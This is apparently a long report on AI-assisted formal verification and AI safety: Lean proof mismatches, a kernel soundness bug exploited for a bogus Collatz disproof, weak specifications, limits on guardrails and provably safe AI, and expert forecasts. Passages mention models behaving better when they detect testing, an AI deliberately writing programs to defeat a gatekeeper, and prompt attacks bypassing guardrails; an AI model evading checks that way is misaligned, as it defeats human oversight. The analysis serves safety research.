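Even when the formal theorem matches the written one, the formal proof may not follow the written argument. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors and produced a valid proof, so Lean confirmed the theorem but not the original proof.

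Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is proved differently. They say the Lean code leaves the paper's argument unchecked, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. A developer's written explanation of why a system is safe could differ from the checked proof in the same way.

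### Flaws in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture holds that a simple procedure (halve an even number, or triple an odd one and add 1) always reaches 1 eventually. The proof had no gaps and Lean accepted it, but it was bogus. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains what went wrong in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

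Lean users can define new types of data, including types nested inside others, such as a tree whose branches are stored in a list. To handle a nested type, Lean's kernel generates a simpler auxiliary definition. If a parameter of the outer type was not used in the data, the auxiliary definition omitted it, and the kernel never fully checked it. A malformed expression in that position let the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which every statement follows.

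Ordinary users could not trigger the bug by accident, because Lean's front end catches such expressions. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

The standard check for such a flaw is to run the proof through a second kernel written by other people. That check also failed here, because the proof exploited an unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug. Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, did not protect against the flaw either, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

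Lawrence Paulson, whose group developed Sledgehammer, concluded in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that second checkers are overrated. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura gave some examples. OpenAI had used an AI specialised in security to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, a second checker, caught all the mistakes the AI found. The record since then is mixed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes an August bug that got past both kernels and another that got past only Lean's.

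These bugs are not known to have overturned any genuine theorem, and this episode did not settle the Collatz conjecture. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) also reports knowing of no AI agent that has yet tried to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

AI has also helped with the repair. Claude wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of "false" unless set theory is inconsistent. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime could still affect it, so Breitner also had AI translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written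 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Better provers should make flaws in checkers rarer, so they are unlikely to delay verification for long.

### Hidden assumptions

A valid proof may depend on an axiom that nobody would accept. Auditors can check for this by having Lean list every axiom the theorem uses. Most mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms, and comparator rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list. Once someone has chosen that list, the check takes no human judgement, but it can produce false alarms. A new release of Lean added the axiom of choice, one of the standard three, to the axiom lists printed for eight of Artificial Wasteland's theorems, even though the theorems' meaning had not changed.

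The list of axioms leaves out conditions written into the theorem itself. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of automatic translation. A model received the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number in its Lean version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition can never hold and the false claim becomes provable without any unusual axioms.

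Engineers were finding such empty proofs long before AI wrote proofs. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes a finding from hardware verification at IBM that typically 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first runs. Every such case pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

### Statements that mean something else

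Suppose a function searches a list L for a target t. It should return the position r where t occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if t isn't there. A plausible specification is

r = −1 or L[r] = t.

For the list 4, 7, 9 and the target 7, a correct program returns 1, and L[1] is 7. But a program that ignores its input and always returns −1 also satisfies the specification. The proof takes one line, every kernel accepts it, and the list of axioms contains nothing suspicious.

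The specification needs a second condition:

if r = −1, then t does not occur in L.

The useless program now fails because it returns −1 for a target that is in the list. A person who reads the specification can notice the missing condition, which a kernel cannot detect.

Small changes in wording can have the same effect. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, meaning that there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. Reversing the quantifiers changes this to "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)," which is true of any function because x can be y itself.

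Some errors in a formal statement come to light when someone tries to prove it, because they make the statement false. The Xena Project post gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. No proof of that version would compile, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Axiom Math's system recently proved a huge theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, in Lean. The post's author considers the existence of that proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right, because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false. About 5,600 lines of definitions matter for the statement, and the author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

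This reassurance is much weaker for software. Mathematicians know what a famous theorem should state and expect it to be hard to prove, while a specification that is too weak makes the engineer's job easier. Sosso and colleagues found that the 161 reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark, half of which are arguably wrong, tend to permit too much.

### What practitioners report

Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic software, had Claude formalize about thirty pages of new arguments for a privacy tool. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of the human work went into the definitions and theorem statements rather than the proofs, and that these took dozens of rounds of review. Claude kept swapping "for every" and "there exists", and it defined attackers who knew less than real ones would. It also couldn't find a good definition of an interactive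 protocol, so people designed one by hand.

The work exposed an error in one of the paper's privacy claims. It took people one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas experts often need ten times as long without AI. Dalal still recommends writing the trusted definitions by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model.

Tolmach and Klaus, who verify software at Runtime Verification, say it is difficult both to choose the property and to show that the formal model matches the real program. They describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a widely used database, and its method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored almost 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

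Keles worries about what readers take "formally verified" to cover. When researchers called seL4 or CompCert verified, others could assume that the theorems were worth proving, because the work had taken years and reputations depended on it. Reviewers examined the claims, and other teams built on them. These systems still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and the number of people able to review it has not grown to match.

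DeMillo and Lipton judge OpenAI's release more harshly, as pollution that wastes scarce human attention. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it. Their objection is too strong for the proofs themselves, since a good kernel can check a proof that nobody reads. But it applies fully to definitions and specifications, where human attention is still the main safeguard.

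### How long the reading takes

By a rough calculation, review quickly becomes the slowest step. Suppose a specialist reads 100 lines of trusted definitions an hour, or 25 if the material is difficult (both speeds are guesses). A 40-hour week then covers 4,000 lines, or 1,000 lines of difficult material.

| What someone has to read | Lines | Weeks at 100 lines an hour | Weeks at 25 lines an hour |
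|---|---|---|---|
| A cryptographic protocol like Succinct's | 1,000 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Statement of the classification of finite simple groups | 5,600 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Specifications and processor model for Signal | 26,000 | 6.5 | 26 |

At either speed, one person would need longer to read the Signal project's trusted base than the four weeks the team took to complete the whole project. Several readers could share the job, and later projects could reuse the processor model without reviewing it again. But making proofs easier to produce would not change any figure in the table.

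Succinct's experience leads to the same conclusion. Suppose AI has cut the human work from 10 times as long as writing the paper to 1.5 times, and two-thirds of what remains goes into statements and definitions. Automating the rest of the proof work would then only cut the total to the time it takes to write the paper.

Forecasts based on the falling cost of proofs will therefore give dates that are too early for any property that needs its own specification. They should be more accurate for properties that many programs share, such as memory safety.

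### Whether AI can take over the review

AI already writes specifications, with uneven results. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested an agent that translated 227 mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87% of the translations, but only 58% met the test's standard for preserving the original meaning, partly because the agent sometimes changed the meaning while fixing errors that Lean had reported.

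*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how formal specifications affect ordinary programming, using 500 real problems from open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 95% of them when given a correct formal specification, up from 85% without one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the specifications that failed covered only part of the required behaviour, as in the search example.

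A model that sees the code may also copy its mistakes into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs along with the requirements. When a faulty program satisfied the resulting specification, it was usually because the model had followed the code, not because the specification was merely too weak. It seems safer to have the specification written before the model sees any code.

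AI does better as a reviewer. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 specifications it had written, 191 of which tests had shown to be faulty. It passed 49 of the faulty ones and 310 of the other 336. The share of faulty specifications fell from 36% before the review to 14% among those that passed. This makes the review a useful filter, but not enough on its own to support a safety claim. Newer models will probably do better, and a different model might catch mistakes that the model that wrote the specification tends to repeat.

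Agents can also support their objections with evidence that people can check quickly. Sosso and colleagues used agents to find more than four times as many faulty specifications in CLEVER as earlier automated testing had found. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that no program could satisfy a given specification. *SWE-Proof* required a specification to reject both the original faulty code and most versions of the correct program that had one small change. The program that always returns −1 would have exposed the weak search specification in this way.

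These methods could cut the reading time several-fold, and people would then mainly decide the cases that AI reviewers flag. Some of those cases can't be decided from the text alone. In 13 of CLEVER's problems, the plain-language description had a valid reading that differed from the reference. Claude could propose several readings of a description, but only the person who wanted the program could say which one they meant.

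## Theoretical arguments about what can be proved

Some researchers think nobody will ever prove a powerful AI system safe, however good provers become, while others think only proof could make such a system safe. Both sides cite theorems, but several of these theorems establish less than people have concluded from them.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. "Never produces harmful output" is such a behaviour, assuming harm has been defined.

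In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides which ones may run. The rule is that programs must never open a certain safe. One program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program follows the rule only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. A program could instead run any other computation and open the safe if that computation ever stops. A gatekeeper that judged all such programs correctly could tell whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

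If a program opens the safe, running it for long enough will reveal this, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program. For any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that the rules fail to approve. This program searches for a proof that the rules approve it, and opens the safe if it finds one. The rules cannot approve it, because it would then open the safe. So it never finds a proof and never opens the safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rules.

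*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI systems that modify themselves. It concludes that no algorithm can certify in advance that a verified safety property will still hold after the next modification.

These theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but they allow proofs about particular programs, such as the sorting function. A system that rewrites itself could keep its current version until it had a proof that the new one was safe. It would have to forgo some safe improvements that it couldn't prove safe, but that may be acceptable.

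### Finite networks and restricted programs

An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always stops. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes its properties decidable. If the input has L bits, a program can check all 2ᴸ possible inputs. This is impossible in practice for a language model, since a prompt of only 1,000 tokens takes about 16,600 bits.

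Cleverer methods can't always avoid this much computation. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that can always tell whether a program will open the safe within T steps must take roughly T steps on some programs. A program with m bits of memory can pass through up to 2ᵐ states before it repeats one, so T may have to be as large as 2ᵐ to cover everything the program could do. Like the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks, this result concerns the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe, and found that running each for 128 steps exposed all the known unsafe ones. The hard cases were programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. This is only slightly reassuring for AI safety, because a capable model might write such programs on purpose.

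A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by refusing whatever it cannot prove safe. Linux does this with eBPF, a system for running small add-on programs inside the kernel. Its verifier rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite in a form it can check. Steve Omohundro, a leading advocate of provably safe AI, gives the same answer to people who raise the halting problem. He says nobody needs to verify arbitrary software if engineers design their software to be verifiable. This is a good answer for new code, but it doesn't help with an existing network that nobody designed with proof in mind.

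Melo and colleagues also suggest putting a filter around the network. Let M(i) be the network's output for input i, and let J be a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. The whole system returns

M(i) if J accepts it, and a fixed harmless reply otherwise.

It is easy to prove that J accepts everything this system returns, whatever the network does. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing J.

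### The NIST result on guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that block forbidden requests. NIST describes the proof as an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic.

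In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev starts his proof from an idealised AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof.

The argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, take the statement

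every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. A program can search through blocked prompts and possible proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. Only the value of n changes in this program, and writing it down takes about log₂ n bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. If it found a proof, this 10,020-bit program would output a prompt that supposedly needs a program of over a million bits. So the checker can never accept such a proof, even though infinitely many of the statements are true.

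The unprovable truths concern how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether a guardrail catches it. By definition, x is a prompt that the policy blocks. Vassilev concludes that every policy will let some adversarial prompts through, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. A chatbot that answers ten harmless questions and blocks everything else is a counterexample, because the theorem applies to it and yet no harmful prompt gets through. Such a chatbot would be of little use, and the theorem leaves open whether a guardrail can be both robust and useful.

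Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. The proof allows for a case in which short programs can output every blocked prompt. In that case, the statement about x is false, so the lack of a proof does not show a limitation.

NIST recommends that developers keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible with or without the theorem, and experience supports it better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. The proof does not show how to find a working prompt or how many resources the search would take. Vassilev hopes that defenders can make it take more resources than attackers have.

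### The case for relying on proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only reliable way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Such an AI might deceive people or find flaws in their software, but it could not prove a false theorem, so people who checked its proofs could use its work without trusting it.

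Tegmark and Omohundro want to build such checks into machines. Their "provable contracts" are secure devices that act only after checking a proof that the action follows the rules. They give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. Under their proposal, data centres would not run uncertified AI programs, the DNA synthesis machine would not make the virus without a proof of safety, and the drones would not fly without one.

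Their argument that nothing weaker than proof is enough rests on another theorem by Gödel, the completeness theorem, which shows that any statement true in every model of the axioms has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

This is correct in principle, but the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, and some of its properties may have no proof much shorter than a check of every state. A system can therefore be safe even though nobody will ever prove that it is. A failed search for a proof leaves the defenders unsure whether an attack exists.

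A better argument is that testing is weak. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A model might also recognise when it is being tested and behave better. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports developing better theory, but bridge builders also relied on safety margins and inspections, and hardly ever used machine-checked proofs.

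### When the world model is wrong

The programme that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets out has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A delivery vehicle shows how they fit together. An AI proposes a speed v, and there is an obstacle at a distance d. The world model assumes that the brakes slow the vehicle at a rate a, so it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The specification requires it to stop before the obstacle, so the verifier checks that

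v²/(2a) < d.

Suppose the braking deceleration a is set to 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second, and the obstacle is 12 metres away. The calculated stopping distance is 10 metres, so the verifier approves. But if the road is wet and the true value of a is 4, the vehicle needs 12.5 metres and hits the obstacle. The proof contained no error, but it relied on a value of a that was too high for the wet road.

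*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for cautious models that cover every relevant effect of the system. If the model assumed a was only 3, the vehicle would have to slow to just under 8.5 metres per second. It would be safe on the wet road but would also drive more slowly on dry ones.

A guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm. Suppose a verifier proves that this probability is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The total is then at most

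0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

A better prover might reduce the first number to one in a billion, but the total would still be about 1%.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." The developer still has to convince people that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, would rather put the effort into working out directly what could go wrong. Moving the problem can still be useful, because an explicit assumption is easier to test. For example, an engineer can measure how fast a vehicle brakes on a wet road, but nobody knows how to measure whether an AI is "safe".

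But few situations are as simple as braking. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

### Physics, biology and missing data

Critics of these proposals point out that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a prover could deduce what will happen. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

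Omohundro replies that the known laws of physics already cover everyday life. The Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, agrees with experiments at all the energies found in ordinary machines and living things. That may well be right, but nobody can use these laws to calculate what a new virus would do to a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

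A prediction also needs data about the starting conditions. Google researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain collected 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 billion terabytes, and the map would still not show what the brain was doing at any moment.

Omohundro answers that a proof often needs no simulation. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. Its energy,

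E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

stays constant as its speed v and its distance x from the centre change. Since neither term can be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight keeps moving. One line of algebra covers all future times, whereas a simulation would have to stop somewhere. The proof does assume that nobody pushes the weight, and an adversary might.

The same approach could work for DNA synthesis if the rule were narrow enough. Engineers could plausibly prove that the screening software in a synthesis machine rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens. But the machine might still make a new pathogen that isn't on the list, and a capable AI might design one. Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario requires a stronger proof, that a design is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may shorten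 that a great deal, but a better theorem prover alone would not provide the biological knowledge that the proof needs.

Omohundro also cites bridges, which engineers build with confidence by following tested design rules. Engineers could write those rules in Lean and use it to check that a bridge designed by an AI follows them. This would be useful and wouldn't require a complete theory of steel. But the evidence for the rules would still come from experiments and past failures, and no comparable set of tested rules exists for AI systems.

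Proving that a program will do no harm elsewhere is harder still. A program might send a series of ordinary requests to someone else's server and trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, a prover would need a description of every system the program could reach. Proving that a server will withstand any request requires a description of only that server. Omohundro therefore emphasizes securing infrastructure so that even a hostile AI could not break into it. That would remove some of the most serious dangers, but an AI could still cause harm by persuading people.

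### Writing provable programs instead

Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect anyone to prove much about large language models directly, since their inner workings look "far too messy". They propose using neural networks to discover algorithms, then having AI rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code. Each program would come with a machine-checkable proof that it met its specification, as in the proof-carrying code that George Necula developed in the 1990s. Powerful hardware would run only programs with such proofs.

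They argue that the great strength of neural networks is learning, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, conventional software should be able to run it just as well. The model could write that software itself, or a second AI could extract the algorithm by studying the first model's weights.

Models can already write verified code when given a precise specification. Extracting algorithms from networks has worked only on a small scale, such as from tiny transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Nobody knows how much of a language model's ability could be turned into readable code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a physicist who could program a way to steer a rocket but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother.

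Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to remain worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If so, companies will keep using networks for those tasks, and the networks will still need other safety measures. Using AI only as a tool that answers questions would not be enough either, because someone can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a robot carry it out.

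Tegmark and Omohundro would also let an untrusted network propose actions if the network proved each one safe. This could work for a vehicle's speed, where the rule is a formula, but not for an essay that must not mislead its readers, because no formula defines "mislead". A program can also meet its specification and still do harm that the specification leaves out, for example by revealing a secret through how long it takes to answer.

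### Systems that nobody can specify

In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds distinguishes between verification that is difficult and verification that is "merely expensive". Verifying GCC, a very large compiler, would be expensive, but CompCert has shown how to do it. Verifying a web browser would be difficult, because nobody can state precisely what a browser is supposed to do. Dodds thinks this is true of most software, and that for many systems no precise and coherent specification is possible.

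In Dodds's view, useful specifications are usually mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They describe a system with a clear boundary, they change little when the system changes, and the system's designers and users agree on them. Formal verification has had its main successes with compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, which have specifications of this kind.

But proving something useful about a system doesn't require a full specification of it. For example, proving that a browser has no memory errors doesn't require defining everything a browser should do. The crash proofs for 123 libraries worked this way.

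Properties of AI systems vary in how well they meet Dodds's conditions. "No program in this sandbox can open a network connection" meets all of them, while "The model never helps anyone make a weapon" fails most of them because it has no agreed definition.

Developers can sometimes replace such a wish with a rule about visible actions, as Pérez-Acle recommends. They could, for example, require an agent to get a signed approval before it sends any order to a laboratory. A prover might well establish that the software enforces this rule, but the proof would not show whether the person who signed understood the order.

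### An objection from the 1970s

In the 1977 version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail in its primary purpose". In the better-known 1979 version, they argue more mildly that proofs will never be as important to software as they are to mathematics. Besides their point about how mathematicians come to believe theorems, they raise three practical difficulties: the gap between small textbook algorithms and large working systems, the constant changes to software, and the complexity of real specifications.

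Lipton, who co-wrote the paper, recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) that it still drew complaints of overreach when an editor chose it for a collection of classics. The complaint is fair about the paper's argument from size, since the seL4 team verified a working kernel and AI agents have since verified parts of Signal. Changes to programs are also becoming less of an obstacle, because agents can repair proofs that would once have taken a specialist months. The paper's argument about specifications has held up best.

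In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accept that proving and programming are social activities, but see no conflict with formal verification, which can make collaboration easier. The AI agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem relied on formal verification to build on one another's results.

### What better provers would change

Better provers weaken the objections about the cost, length and upkeep of proofs. But even cheap proofs may not become common without outside pressure because, as Kleppmann notes, the cost of a bug often falls on users instead of the developer who could have prevented it.

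| Objection | Effect of better provers | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs cost too much | Much weaker | Making developers pay for the harm their bugs cause |
| Software is too large and changes too often | Weaker | Programs with clear, reusable parts |
| A network's weights are too complicated | Weaker only where short proofs exist | Networks trained to have more structure |
| No algorithm can judge every program | None, but developers can avoid the problem | Running only programs that come with a proof |
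| The world model may be wrong | None | Experiments, measurements and safety margins |
| Nobody can state the property | None | Narrower rules that people agree on |

The "none" entries apply to better proof search alone. The general models that now write proofs could also help scientists build better world models and developers write specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro are counting on this kind of progress. But experiments take time, and people still have to agree on what they want.

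The proofs may also come too late. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need to be an AGI before it can turn all its knowledge into code. Their second method, extracting algorithms from a network's weights, is partly meant to avoid that wait. If reliable models of biology or human behaviour also require such an AI, people will have to decide whether to build and run it before they have the proofs.

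Some supporters of proof-based safety have turned to more immediate goals. In late 2025, a newsletter named after the Guaranteed Safe AI programme changed its name to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Its writer still liked the programme's original paper but found it "very scifi", and saw more value in easier, less controversial work that nobody would otherwise do, such as using formal methods to keep an AI confined.

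## Expert surveys and dated predictions

In June 2020 three computer scientists asked leading figures in formal methods what they expected of their field. About three months later Polu and Sutskever published GPT-f, a language model that wrote proof steps. The survey therefore records what specialists expected just before language models changed the field.

### What 130 experts expected in 2020

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) put 30 questions to 170 people chosen for their standing in the field. The 130 who replied included three Turing Award winners. One question was whether they expected a "game changer" in formal methods, and by when.

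| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 0% | 0 |
| Within 5 years | 12.3% | 16 |
| Within 10 years | 17.7% | 23 |
| Within 25 years | 6.9% | 9 |
| Not really | 33.8% | 44 |
| No answer | 29.2% | 38 |

Of the 92 people who gave an answer, 39 (42%) expected a "game changer" by mid-2030, and nearly half expected none at all. The survey did not define the term, but AI that can prove properties of existing software within weeks surely qualifies. In mid-2025, the best model could prove only 4.9% of the tasks in the VERINA benchmark. The large software proofs came in autumn 2026. So the 16 respondents who expected a game changer by mid-2025 were about a year too early, the 23 who answered "within 10 years" were right, and most of the others were too pessimistic.

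Few respondents seem to have guessed where the next breakthrough would come from. In the comments, they cited SAT and SMT solvers as the last one, and suggested that the next might come from correct-by-construction control software, code generated from models, big data or quantum computing, among other candidates. One person did suggest combining solvers with machine learning.

Garavel and colleagues also asked whether AI or quantum computing would eventually replace formal methods, and 93% of respondents thought not. In 38 of the 72 comments on the question, respondents argued that AI and formal methods could strengthen each other, for instance by having AI guide a prover's search. That was a fair description of research in 2020. None of the comments quoted on this question describes an AI that writes whole proofs itself.

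The respondents were also rather hopeful about their own methods. 60% said that formal methods could "definitely" or "probably" make software development cheaper, although seL4's proof had taken about nine times as much effort as designing and programming the kernel. This is partly because the survey defined formal methods broadly enough to include light, automatic checks. When asked where formal methods would be most useful, 78% chose generating test cases, and only 45% chose certifying the final code.

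### What they thought stood in the way

Respondents could choose up to 12 of the obstacles Garavel and colleagues listed. The table shows some of their choices, with a judgement on how much AI provers help.

| Obstacle to wider use in industry | Share who chose it | Do AI provers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% | Yes, with writing proofs; less with specifications |
| Academic tools are limited and poorly maintained | 66.9% | Yes, AI can build and maintain tools |
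| Steep learning curve | 63.8% | Yes |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% | A little |
| Companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% | No |
| Poor fit with certification standards | 46.9% | No |
| Too costly, with no immediate benefit | 26.9% | Yes |
| Too slow for release schedules | 17.7% | Yes |

Cost and speed, where AI has made the most obvious difference, ranked low on the list. If the experts were right, the use of proofs will spread more slowly than their falling cost would lead us to expect, because much of the resistance comes from habits and incentives. Several respondents called for regulations or standards that require formal methods, and one thought nothing else could make a major difference.

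Ninety percent of respondents thought formal methods would definitely or probably spread more widely in industry "eventually", a forecast that is almost impossible to refute because it has no date. They split almost evenly on who the future users would be, with 55 choosing a large number of mainstream engineers and 57 a small number of skilled experts.

One participant, Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the B method used to verify railway software, did give a timeframe. He observed that railway companies had embraced formal methods while aerospace companies resisted them, and he expected such resistance to last another thirty years, until about 2050. AI has not refuted this prediction, since it has changed how much work proofs take much faster than it has changed the working habits of aircraft makers.

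### Surveys about AI systems

A smaller survey deals with AI directly. For the RAND report *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure*, published in June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving asked 23 experts how important and tractable it is to apply formal methods to AI. According to a 2026 Society Speaks web page for public debate about the report, they wanted to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. That infrastructure covers the software around a model and the code that trains and runs it, the first two of the four targets.

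Each of the 23 respondents accounts for over four percentage points. Even if they were a random sample, an even split would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. A panel like this is more useful for identifying promising projects than for measuring what people in the field believe. Two experts can also agree that a project is tractable while one expects it in a year and the other in ten, depending on who funds it.

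*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that proof cannot remove every risk, but that securing even the parts people can define formally leaves an AI agent fewer weaknesses to exploit. The agenda suggests that AI coding agents "could make formal verification practical at scale", but gives no date.

### The Olympiad bet

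The best-documented forecasts of machine reasoning concern the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano records a November 2021 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems.

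Both had thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky did better. A standard way to score such forecasts charges each person −log₂(p) bits when an event to which they gave probability p happens. Christiano loses 3.6 bits and Yudkowsky at most 2.6, a difference of

log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.

Someone who had trusted the two equally on this question should now give Yudkowsky's view twice the weight. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained much less:

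log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

It would take eight such failures to make up for the one success. This is one reason to be careful about small probabilities and about judging anyone by a single bet, since events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. Problem 6 counted as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases, problem 3 counted instead. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. But that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and the gold-standard systems missed it. AI solved all six problems in 2026, a year too late to count. The outcome Christiano considered unlikely therefore did not happen, but it would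 have if problem 6 had counted in 2024.

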